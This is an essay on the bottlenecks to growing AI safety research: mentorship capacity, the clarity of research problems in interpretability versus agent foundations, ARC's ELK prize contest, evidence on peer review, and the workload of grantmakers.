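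The gap between applicants and jobs is widening. Kidd says that applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70% a year. If they grow by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, the number of applicants per job rises by 20% a year and doubles in about four years. Applications to become a mentor at MATS are also growing by about 50% a year, which suggests that more people are willing to supervise than the programme now uses, though it doesn't show how many of them would be good at it.

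### Why small directions stay small

A fellow usually learns the mentor's direction, so the subjects offered today influence what future mentors will know. Garg set out to map the current subjects in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026). He collected projects and mentors' streams from the public lists of four programmes, MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each with its research themes. He treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

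Lists like these are good evidence of what mentors offer but poor evidence of what newcomers want, because they leave out applicants who would have chosen a subject that nobody taught. A direction may have few projects because it has few mentors, its mentors are too busy, or the programme rejected their proposals. A mentor may appear as a single stream whether they have one fellow or eight. The lists also leave out doctoral students and junior staff at companies, so they probably understate directions that train people mostly in universities.

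*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* gives a much rougher division, in which more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, mainly experiments on language models. The rest do theoretical work, which would include agent foundations. It says that most teams on fellowships also do empirical work. The 80% figure is the author's estimate, not a count.

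Even if newcomers had no preference between directions, they would go where there are places. If one direction has 40 mentors and another has 4, and both grow at the 13% a year of the growth model, the large one gains about five mentors in the first year and the small one gains half a mentor. After ten years they have about 136 and 14, so the small direction still has only a tenth as many mentors. It is also more fragile, since losing one mentor at the start would have removed a quarter of its places.

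In practice, newcomers have preferences, and several of these preferences favour the larger direction. An interpretability fellow can apply to several AI companies, where people know the mentor and understand the work. An agent foundations fellow has fewer possible employers and fewer people who can vouch for them. A sensible newcomer who finds both subjects equally interesting will often pick interpretability.

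Training programmes add to this when they recruit to suit their existing mentors. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written by someone inside MATS, says that MATS selects fellows to fit its established mentors and is far from ideal for people who might start new directions. Such people often take years to develop, and few employers want them before they succeed. The post suggests they need a programme of 12 to 24 months, while MATS at the time lasted ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, tries to fill part of that gap, but it had only 31 alumni in the data above, compared with 218 for MATS.

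Funders may strengthen the pattern too. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd for The Cognitive Revolution, recalled a remark in the 2024 study that funders much prefer expanding organisations with recognisable research directions to paying for entirely new ideas. Kidd agreed that the field has tended to concentrate on whichever agendas look best at the time, and thinks it should pursue a wider range.

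This doesn't prove that the small directions deserve more people, because mentors may have gathered in interpretability because it is more promising. In that case, newcomers are right to follow them. Kidd thinks that the main empirical directions still need more people, and that a good iterator should not give up productive work to look for a new paradigm. MATS alumni have also started new lines of work despite the programme's design. Kidd mentions Jesse Hoogland, who leads Timaeus, and Paul Riechers of Simplex, two organisations that apply ideas from mathematics and physics to neural networks. The size of a direction reflects both past decisions about where to train people and the value of the work, and we can't separate these influences by counting mentors.

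### Would more organisations solve the problem?

Some founders of alignment organisations doubt that mentors are the real limit. They argued in 2023 that many rejected applicants could already do useful work, but that the field had too few organisations to employ them and existing groups were growing too slowly to take them in. In their view, a new group does not need a brilliant agenda at the start, because it can spend its first year replicating and extending other people's work. They also argued that managers from other industries could learn to lead research, and that some good potential mentors were working at large companies where they supervised hardly anyone. They thought little would be lost if a new group failed after a year, because most of its members would otherwise have done no alignment work.

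In 2023 one founder who was hiring guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one was for people who would need up to six months and "decent mentorship". Most of the supposed surplus therefore depended on mentorship, which others said was lacking.

Money was also scarcer then. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors, had collapsed the year before, and some groups that wanted to hire could not afford to. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its yearly commitments between 2024 and 2025, but the employers Teichman interviewed at the end of 2025 still described supervision as a major bottleneck. This suggests that money was not the only obstacle, although some of the 2025 grants had probably not yet led to jobs.

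Other evidence supports the founders. In 2023 they complained that well under half of MATS fellows found jobs straight after the programme, and MATS now says 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many of those alumni had years to find a job, but the field has clearly absorbed more people than a strict limit on supervision would suggest. Kidd also thinks the field may have too few founders. One MATS alumnus, Marius Hobbhahn, went on to start Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

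Both sides can be right about the rejected applicants, because employers can't tell in advance who will need help. Suppose, as before, that a mentor working alone produces four units of output, as much as four juniors. A recruit who can work independently adds one unit and takes none of the mentor's time. A recruit who needs help adds half a unit but takes up 30% of the mentor's time, which reduces the mentor's output by 1.2 units, so the group loses 0.7 units overall. An employer should then hire only candidates with at least a 41% chance of being independent. If the next hundred applicants each have a 35% chance, the employer is right to reject them all, even though about 35 of them would have done well.

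A funder could support those hundred people directly, as independent researchers or in new groups of their own. Those who did not do well would then take up none of the mentor's time. At $150,000 a year each, the funder would pay about $430,000 a year for every person who does well. A funder with more money than mentors might reasonably accept that high cost. It would still need someone to judge which of the hundred to keep funding after the first year.

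New groups without mentors would probably help some directions much more than others. In interpretability, beginners can rerun published experiments on a different model and see whether their results match. Agent foundations has far fewer results that a beginner can check this way, so such a group could work for a year without knowing whether it had made progress.

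## What do unclear problems and missing tools do to a direction?

A beginner can manage with little supervision if somebody has prepared a good problem. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, collected many in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022). One is to work out how a small trained neural network adds five-digit numbers.

This problem suits a newcomer for several reasons. The question is specific, and there is a place to start. Researchers had already explained how a similar network does modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), so a newcomer can check whether this network uses the same method. They can also test their progress, because a correct explanation should predict which sums go wrong when they switch off part of the network. The network is small and trains quickly, so the whole project can fit into weeks or a few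 months.

One question in agent foundations is when an AI system that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe. Abram Demski (2024) describes this as his main research programme in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. The question is easy to state, but a newcomer would not know how to start working on it. They would first have to choose a mathematical description of an agent and of rewriting, and each choice leads to a different problem. A mentor can choose for them, but has to work out a new project for each person.

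### The cost to mentors

The invented direction in the growth model has six mentors with three juniors each. Suppose each mentor has 336 hours for supervision every six months, and a six-month project takes 52 hours of meetings. If the mentor also spends 60 hours defining the project, each junior takes 112 hours of the mentor's time, so the mentor can supervise three. If someone has already prepared the problem and the mentor needs only 10 hours to match it to a junior, each junior takes 62 hours and the mentor can supervise five.

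The direction then has room for 30 juniors instead of 18, and can use $6 million a year instead of $4.2 million. In the growth formula, a span of five raises yearly growth from 13% to about 22%, so the direction doubles in three and a half years instead of almost six.

The mentors save no time, however, if they prepare the problems themselves at 60 hours each and use each one only once. They save time when one person prepares problems for many groups, or when several juniors work on variants of the same problem.

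Shared software has similar economics. Suppose a software library costs $400,000 a year to build and maintain, and saves each junior two months of programming, worth $25,000. It pays for itself once 16 juniors use it. With 50 juniors it saves $1.25 million a year, but with five only $125,000. A small direction may therefore lack good tools because its present size doesn't justify the cost, even if the tools would help it grow.

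### How interpretability became easier to enter

Early work in mechanistic interpretability mostly studied networks that classify images. By 2022 most of the research was about language models, and researchers had some results to build on, such as the discovery of "induction heads", components that help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. Researchers first found these in tiny two-layer models and then in every language model anyone had examined.

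Nanda's list covered nine areas, from toy models to game-playing agents, and graded the problems by difficulty from A to D. He guessed that a beginner with some preparation could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks. B problems would take at least several weeks, and a C problem could fill a two- or three-month internship. D problems were ambitious ideas that somebody still had to turn into projects. He also marked the problems he found exciting and added advice on common mistakes.

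Nanda had written a software library, TransformerLens, for the same audience. It loads a published language model and lets the user record or change its internal activity with a few lines of code. Many of the problems needed only GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that runs on an ordinary computer. He also built a website showing which texts most strongly activate each neuron in several models, so a beginner could start looking for patterns without running anything. A volunteer, Jay Bailey, put all the problems into a spreadsheet where people could look for collaborators.

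Nanda also promoted the list, describing his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* as partly an advertisement for it. But he warned that good research is especially hard to learn without a mentor, that his own time was limited, and that beginners might do better to approach doctoral students.

In 2023 interpretability became the largest subject among AI safety papers at conferences, overtaking adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model. The shared tools kept improving, and in 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, some with a recognisable meaning. Few newcomers could have made their own collection, because training these networks takes a lot of computing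 power.

Later lists were written for other readers. For *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), 29 researchers reviewed the direction's progress and main unsolved problems, and Apollo Research compiled their views for the funder Schmidt Sciences. Many of these problems are far too big for a beginner, and some are conceptual. For example, researchers still disagree about what the basic units of a network's computation are. Interpretability also has many unclear problems, but a newcomer can do useful work before anyone solves them.

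### Why agent foundations is hard to divide into projects

Demski's question shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it has to rely on a general principle that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, gets in the way. Write □P for "P is provable" and ⊢ for "the system proves". Then:

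if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P

If a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. An agent that accepted that conditional for every statement could therefore prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe. An agent can consistently trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor's own successor would need a still weaker one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013.

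The logic is exact, but it's unclear how much it matters for AI systems that don't choose their actions by proof. A newcomer could try to repair the proof-based agent, replace it with one that reasons in probabilities, or argue that both are the wrong model. That choice may matter more than any of the technical work that follows. Demski thinks confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, is still the bottleneck to progress in AI safety. If so, a mentor often can't hand over a written problem, because writing it would be most of the research.

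In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, three people who want the direction to grow discussed its difficulties. Matt MacDermott thinks better formal theories of agency may be within reach, mainly because people have spent so little time looking for them. But he knew of no good introduction to the field for academics, especially one respectable enough to help them justify a project. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel pointed out that a group may solve three parts of a question, get stuck on the fourth and have little to show outsiders.

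He also said that money does not persuade academics to change subject, and that they have to believe the problem is solvable, interesting and suited to methods they already know. If he is right, a larger grant will recruit few professors until someone shows them such a problem.

MacDermott would use $500,000 and two capable staff to pair juniors with experienced researchers in fields such as information theory. The direction has many juniors who have read widely about alignment but have no mentor. They would work as the researchers' assistants, and each pair would look for a connection between the researcher's field and alignment. The junior would know about mistakes that others had already made, which a busy professor might otherwise repeat. Nora Ammann, the third participant, put more weight on workshops and other ways for experts to get to know the problems.

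### MIRI's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was for years the main employer in agent foundations. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it concentrated on the subject from 2013 and moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. At the end of 2020 it concluded that this programme had "largely failed". MIRI hired for what it called "unusual and constrained research niches", and often sent researchers and engineers who did not obviously fit them to Redwood Research, another alignment group.

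Lack of money does not seem to explain MIRI's retreat from alignment research. In 2020 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI about $7.7 million over two years, and late that year MIRI began to scale back the research. In 2023 it turned to policy and public communication.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to that month's MIRI newsletter, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered hosting the team as a separate group with its own donors, but decided against it. In the terms used earlier, MIRI's estimate of the return on this work had fallen below its bar. One employee, writing during MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, still thought the team had been a "slam dunk at the time" and that its ideas had become central to discussions of agency.

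The departure left experienced researchers without salaries. In August 2024 Demski had been out of work for over a month, had no grant yet and was asking for monthly donations online. A reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level, then $50, to make a living. The model in which mentors are the binding constraint does not fit this case, because a mentor was available but unpaid.

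Funding the whole team would also have been a problem because, according to someone who was helping its members, they had not yet agreed on leaders or an agenda. He and another commenter thought an umbrella organisation for independent researchers would suit them better than a common plan.

### People and money in the two directions

There seems to be no published estimate of how much money either direction receives, and the staffing figures are indirect. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes a five-day conference in March 2026, the third in its series, with about 35 places. Dovetail, a small fellowship, was also training newcomers to agent foundations in 2025 and 2026. By comparison, Sharkey's review of interpretability had 29 authors from 18 organisations, almost as many people as the conference had places.

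If the direction had 35 full-time researchers at $200,000 each, it would cost $7 million a year, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. The true number of researchers could be higher, since the conference had limited space, or lower, since some attendees probably had other jobs.

If a fifth of the roughly 600 technical staff in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* worked on interpretability, those 120 people would cost $24 million a year, excluding computing. The fifth is a guess, but the direction clearly has access to larger sums. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, raised $50 million from investors in April 2025.

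Some donors would like to spend more on agent foundations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he still values such work. He struggled to find good applications of any kind in 2021, but by 2025 the fund had more good applications than it could support. He doesn't say how many of these were for agent foundations.

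### A prize for a conceptual problem

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, tried to turn a conceptual problem it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) into one that outsiders could work on.

In ARC's example, an AI system watches a diamond through a camera and predicts what the camera will show next. A thief takes the diamond and fakes the video so that it looks normal. The system's internal state may still contain the fact that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a way to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions about what is really happening.

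People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that predicts what a human would believe after watching the video. The two differ only when the human is fooled. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training therefore gives the system no reason to prefer telling the truth.

The rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* gave newcomers a starting point and a way to recognise progress. ARC listed all the situations it knew of in which existing methods would fail. To earn $5,000, an entrant had to propose a training method that worked in all of them, so that ARC would need a new counterexample to defeat it. A promising idea that was new to ARC could earn $50,000. ARC encouraged "dumb" questions and offered to tell people whether a rough outline was on track.

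Several entrants proposed penalising reporters whose answers change suddenly. They imagined a thief putting up a fake picture at different speeds. A viewer would see a slow thief do it, but a fast enough thief could do it between two frames. As the thief speeds up, an honest reporter's answer remains that the diamond is gone, while the answer of a reporter that imitates a human suddenly switches to the diamond being safe. ARC replied that the system might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

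ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won $50,000. The awards totalled $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal received.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, entered the contest but could not win a prize because he was on ARC's board. His proposals would have earned $15,000. He had almost no formal technical education, though he had often talked about AI with Christiano, and he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. If each of the 197 proposals took that long, ARC got two to three working years of thought for roughly what it would have cost to employ a junior researcher for the same time.

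Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, though some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. Karnofsky wasn't excited by his own proposals, but he felt he now understood why the problem was hard. One of ARC's aims was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000, later joined ARC, but he was already an alignment researcher at OpenAI.

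After the contest, ARC researcher Mark Xu still put the chance of a full solution at about one in three. Later in 2022, ARC published a paper on the "presumption of independence", which had become central to its approach to ELK. This means estimating a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until there is a reason not to. ARC wanted to make this method mathematically precise. It had replaced its question with a more technical one, which probably suits mathematicians better but is a worse fit for most other newcomers.

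### Other explanations for the contrast

Interpretability had advantages that did not come from a problem list or a software library. OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this research before Nanda published his problems, so a beginner could hope for a job. The experiments were cheap, and even a small result could become a conference paper, which doctoral students need. ChatGPT's release in November 2022, just before the list, also increased interest in almost everything to do with language models. The growth in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of the list's effect.

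Quick experiments are one reason some problems are clear, so the two are hard to separate. When a test takes an afternoon, a beginner soon learns if an idea is wrong. A funder can't give agent foundations such quick feedback by paying someone to write a list of problems.

Many people attempted ELK even though it had no cheap experiments and promised no quick publication. The earlier AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, invited alignment work in general. Its four rounds received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to LessWrong's page on the prize. ELK attracted almost twice their combined total in under two months. Posing a specific problem probably helped, but the field had also grown by 2022 and ARC was offering a lot of money. The organisers of the earlier contest also blamed its low prestige and the time it took to run.

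MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they thought AI was advancing too quickly for the work to pay off, not because they couldn't find projects for newcomers. Better introductory problems would not have changed their minds.

### Can a problem be stated too early?

A clear problem can attract many people to the wrong question. Nanda chose problems for his list that beginners could easily make progress on, and said he left out many important ones because they were less concrete. If newcomers follow such a list, work in a direction may shift toward easy problems and away from important ones.

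Lists also go out of date. In July 2024 Nanda added a note to his list saying that he no longer recommended it, partly because it didn't mention sparse autoencoders, which had become one of the areas that interested him most. In March 2025 his team at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results.

ELK drew a similar complaint. ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, for any AI system it could imagine. Xu said ARC was unlikely to relax this requirement until it found a fundamental reason the problem was impossible, or had gone a long time without progress. A commenter replied that this "locks out the most promising directions". He argued that many different systems can fit the same training data, so a solution has to use some fact about how real systems are built. A method that must work for all of them can't use such a fact, in his view.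 The strict standard did let ARC reject a bad idea without building anything.

The cost of a badly chosen problem depends on its size. A five-week project costs about $14,000 at a salary of $150,000. Even if it fails, the beginner still learns something, which Nanda counts as a success. A three-year project on the wrong formal model of an agent costs $450,000 and may train someone in methods that nobody needs. So it makes sense to publish small problems early and be more careful with large ones.

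Agent foundations has left its questions open and has still run into this danger. Ammann has seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency that had no clear link to AI risks. If they had written down the problem and why it mattered for alignment, somebody could have told them sooner that the link was unclear.

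## Who can judge the work when there are few experts?

Noticing that a puzzle about agency is no longer relevant to alignment requires understanding both the puzzle and how solving it was meant to help. Funders need someone with this understanding before a grant, to judge whether the problem matters and whether the applicant can make progress on it, and again afterwards, to judge whether the results were good. The later judgment affects who gets more money and whose work newcomers copy.

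In some directions, outsiders can check part of the work. In interpretability, any competent programmer can test whether switching off a pattern in a model has the effect its discoverer predicted. In agent foundations, a logician can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but hardly anyone outside agent foundations can say whether those assumptions describe anything like a real AI system.

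Suppose a direction has ten specialists, in groups of four, three and three, and someone in the largest group applies for a grant. The funder shouldn't rely on the applicant's three colleagues, whose own group would get the money. Of the six specialists in the other groups, two have written papers with the applicant and four are applying to the same funder. A year later, the funder still has only these six to assess the results. If they share a mistaken belief about which formalism is promising, they will probably misjudge both the proposal and the results.

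Funders have known about the problem of conflicts of interest for years. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a reader asked a fund that supported independent alignment researchers how it handled them. The fund replied that it would probably have a more formal policy by the next round.

### How well specialists judge work close to their own

The best evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists score grant applications. Applicants have long suspected these scientists of favouring their own subjects. One reviewer described the attitude as "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

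In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li tried to separate this bias from real knowledge. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), covers almost 100,000 applications and explains the method in detail, though its figures may differ a little from the published ones. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited them in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so she couldn't simply compare applicants who had close reviewers with those who did not.

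She got around this by comparing applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members of NIH committees serve for four years and have more influence than temporary members, who are equally qualified. To measure the quality of rejected applications, she looked for papers on the same topic that the applicants published soon afterwards, since many had nearly finished the work they were proposing.

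Each additional permanent committee member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a fairly large improvement in the application would have. But the committees were also better at identifying the strongest work among these applicants, and the correlation Li uses to measure this was more than 50% higher. If the committees had treated these applicants like strangers, the quality of the research NIH funded, judged by later publications and citations, would have fallen by 2 to 3%. In the published version, Li says that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

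This margin is small, and it leaves out one of the drawbacks. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li says that students may avoid a subject that looks like a club. That matters more in a research direction that needs newcomers.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that specialists can also be too harsh. They ran part of a real grant competition on hormone-related diseases at an American medical school and recruited 142 researchers to score 15 proposals each, chosen at random from 150, for a total of 2,130 scores. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

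Boudreau and colleagues found that the reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower, on a ten-point scale, than the most distant reviewers. Relying only on the closest experts would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places in the ranking. The researchers think experts notice more flaws. They also found signs that the experts' rankings were more meaningful than the average of many less expert opinions, especially among the best proposals.

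The most novel proposals also received much lower scores, although a little novelty raised scores. Novelty here means the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in published medical research. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 experiments on the evaluation of research, Boudreau (2026) warns against reading the low scores as proof of prejudice. Nobody can make a proposal more novel without changing what it proposes, so the most novel ideas may have been worse on average.

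So specialists were generous to applicants in their own area at NIH but strict with them at the medical school. This may be because NIH reviewers know whose application they are reading. A specialist may see the flaws in a proposal and still vote for a colleague whose work they respect. If so, hiding the names might let a funder use specialists' expertise with less favouritism, but it is nearly impossible to hide who is applying in a small research direction. Boudreau's review describes a 1990 trial at a medical journal with over 600 reviewers, in which 27% of those who received manuscripts without names worked out who had written them. In a direction with ten specialists, almost every reviewer would recognise the applicant.

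Even good reviewers often disagree. When researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison imitated the NIH process and had 43 reviewers rate applications from the same set of 25, the reviewers agreed very little about which were best. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, describes this as a failure to separate great proposals from good ones, which is harder than spotting bad ones. In the medical school's competition, differences between the proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between the reviewers explained 19%.

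According to Lab Manager's *Researchers*, Arturo Casadevall and his colleagues found that the scores of NIH applications in the top 20% did very little to predict which would produce the most-cited research, though they did separate that group from applications in the bottom half. Boudreau's review likewise concludes that peer review in general is better at rejecting unacceptable work than at ranking good work.

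### From biomedicine to alignment

This last finding probably applies to alignment too. A funder can ask specialists which proposals are hopeless, but should put less trust in their ranking of the rest. Even identifying hopeless proposals is easier in interpretability than in agent foundations, because interpretability researchers have more shared standards. Almost anyone would consider an interpretability proposal weak if it had no way to test its explanation, while two agent foundations researchers may disagree about whether an entire approach is hopeless.

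Li's conclusion that insiders are worth having is harder to apply to a small alignment direction. She could judge insiders by citations, but citations mean little when ten people mostly cite one another. NIH also has about 180 standing committees, so one committee's bias towards a fashionable method doesn't affect most of the budget. In a small alignment direction, the same few people advise every funder.

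The low scores for novel work are especially worrying for young directions. Nearly all work in a new direction combines ideas that nobody has combined before, and reviewers from older fields may mark it down for that. The medical evidence can't show whether they would be right to do so.

### The people who recommend grants

Most alignment funders employ grantmakers, who usually cover several directions and consult specialists when needed, instead of using committees of specialists. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents do this work worldwide, which he called a low-confidence estimate that took him twenty minutes. His guess rose to between 70 and 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and similar roles.

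He expected these people to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or $17 million to $33 million each. At NIH, 180 committees of 25 to 50 people allocate about $20 billion a year, or roughly $2 million to $4 million per member. The comparison is loose because those members are specialists who do this part-time, but each alignment grantmaker is responsible for much more money.

Some grantmakers handle even more. Three investigators on Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team reportedly moved $140 million in 2025, an average of $47 million each. The figure is second-hand, but it fits with the $351 million the organisation reported for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser told applicants they would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly over $100 million.

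Hazell spent two and a half years as a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. He regularly saw proposals that might have merited funding wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He also spent about a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees and writing strategy memos. When he wanted to fund something, he had to explain it to senior staff who knew less about the subject. An idea in agent foundations therefore has to be explained twice, first by the researcher to the grantmaker and then by the grantmaker to the person who approves the money.

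Muehlhauser's claim that money then waits another year depends on how hard it is to hire grantmakers. He says people straight out of university have often done well in the job. But his team can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers, a limit similar to the mentor shortage. Coefficient Giving often ends a hiring round with fewer people than it wanted, and in May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few had applied. One angry commenter didn't believe this. He thought every such post must attract at least ten qualified people, and that organisations in the field reject them over a vague idea of "fit".

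Both Muehlhauser and Hazell wanted more people to apply for these jobs, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. In an earlier comment, Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back technical grants too much. But when his team looked for what it had missed, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. More grantmakers would not have helped much if they had only waited for applications.

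### Why finding projects takes longer than choosing between them

Passive grantmaking means responding to applications, while active grantmaking means defining a missing project and recruiting someone to lead it. Coefficient Giving has moved towards active grantmaking. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they want to support. The governance team stopped taking proposals through its open call to free staff for active work.

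Active grantmaking takes more staff time per dollar because the grantmaker does work that an applicant would otherwise do. They have to learn the area well enough to see what is missing, outline a project, find possible founders, persuade one to take it on, and often help with the first hires. They may still find that nobody suitable wants the job. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a training stream for future grantmakers, lists interviews with outside experts and pitches to researchers among its tasks. Even one section of a call for proposals can require a long literature review.

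Suppose a grantmaker spends 20 hours renewing a $2 million grant and 150 hours on each attempt to start a new organisation. If one attempt in three succeeds, each new organisation takes 450 hours on average. With a first grant of $900,000, the grantmaker moves $2,000 per hour, compared with $100,000 per hour for the renewal. These figures are invented, but a gap of this kind makes active work look very inefficient to anyone who measures grantmakers by the money they move.

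That measure ignores what a small grant can lead to. MATS began as a student side project with a first cohort of five and no permanent full-time staff. Coefficient Giving's first grant to it, in 2019, was $250,000, and the programme now takes around 100 people at a time. Funders like to tell this story, but they seldom publish lists of the small grants that led to nothing.

Jake Mendel, who works on Coefficient Giving's technical team, writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. He does this by writing calls for proposals, pitching research agendas to promising people and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. He can only do this for a direction he understands. Hazell found that even a week or so of reading about a neglected area could be enough to find exciting opportunities.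 This is encouraging for governance, where Hazell worked, but a week is probably too short for someone who doesn't know the mathematics to find out what agent foundations is missing.

### Are there already enough grantmakers?

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post questioned whether AI safety needs more grantmakers. If the field has about 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, there are 28 workers for each grantmaker. If the average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would have fewer than three organisations to look after. Many of the workers also need no grant, and many grants are renewals.

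A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the ratio should be based on how many people could work in the field if someone funded them, not how many already do, and that much of the job is bringing them in. Renewals also take time when the grantmaker helps with strategy or hiring. The commenter was not convinced, arguing that the ratio must matter at some point, because everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do something else if there were one for every worker. The commenter added that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps grantmakers should run projects themselves.

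The sums partly support the reply. Since $1 billion a year is far more than the salaries of everyone already in the field, grantmakers who only funded existing groups would leave a lot of money unspent. But this doesn't show that grantmakers can find good uses for the rest. A grantmaker who brings two capable researchers into the field each year does more than they could as a single researcher. But the commenter is right about grantmakers who mostly approve grants that a colleague would have approved anyway.

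Small directions face a worse choice because the best judge of their work is usually one of their own mentors. If one of the six mentors in the invented direction became a grantmaker, the direction would gain an informed advocate at the funder but lose three supervised places, a sixth of its capacity to use the money.

### Could funders investigate less?

Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving did not lower its standard of investigation. Its grantmakers form their own detailed views about each grant, and they could fund more if they did less of this. Someone else replied that funders in the field seemed to have already become less rigorous over the past year. Coefficient Giving confirms part of this, saying that it has shortened its investigations, makes decisions faster and gives larger grants than before.

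Whether that is wise depends on what else the money could do. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,200 hours a year for investigations, and more than enough proposals of equal size arrive. Count a successful project as 1, and let c be the value of keeping one grant's money for later. If n is the number of grants and p the share that succeed, then:

net value = n × (p − c)

A thorough investigation takes 40 hours and a quick one takes 10. The table uses invented success rates and sets c at 0.4.

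| Investigation | Grants per year | Share that succeed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, thorough | 30 | 70% | 9 |
| Interpretability, quick | 120 | 55% | 18 |
| Agent foundations, thorough | 30 | 60% | 6 |
| Agent foundations, quick | 120 | 30% | −12 |

Quick investigations are better when c is below 0.5 in interpretability, but only when c is below 0.2 in agent foundations, because a grantmaker learns so little there from a quick look. If c is 0.4, a funder short of staff should investigate interpretability grants quickly and make no agent foundations grants. Even though 60% of thoroughly investigated agent foundations grants would succeed, grantmakers would achieve more by spending their time elsewhere.

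The model rests on two assumptions that make lower standards look better than they are. The first is that 120 worthwhile proposals exist, which Favaloro's experience casts doubt on. The second is that a failed project does no harm beyond the wasted money. One commenter thinks Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight. If a grant can speed up something dangerous, more investigation may be worthwhile even when money is plentiful. A failed proof about agents is unlikely to do that, so the risk of harm is a weaker reason to investigate slowly when funding agent foundations than when funding an AI company.

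### Regranting and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Some funders let individual judges decide instead of requiring them to agree. Three judges might score an agent foundations proposal 9, 3 and 3, and an interpretability proposal 6, 6 and 6. A committee that averages the scores picks interpretability, by 6 to 5. If each judge controls a third of the money, the first can fund agent foundations without the others' agreement.

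In regranting, a funder gives someone else a budget to make grants from. A regrantor who already knows the researchers can decide quickly, without needing consensus. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, one individual grantmaker describes looking for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. Some agent foundations projects would fit that description, and a cautious committee might reject them.

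The weakness of regranting is that regrantors fund what they know. A small direction has few people who could become regrantors, and those few would be giving money to colleagues and former co-authors. FAR.AI required an established expert to nominate each researcher, which had the same drawback, since a direction with few established experts gets few nominations.
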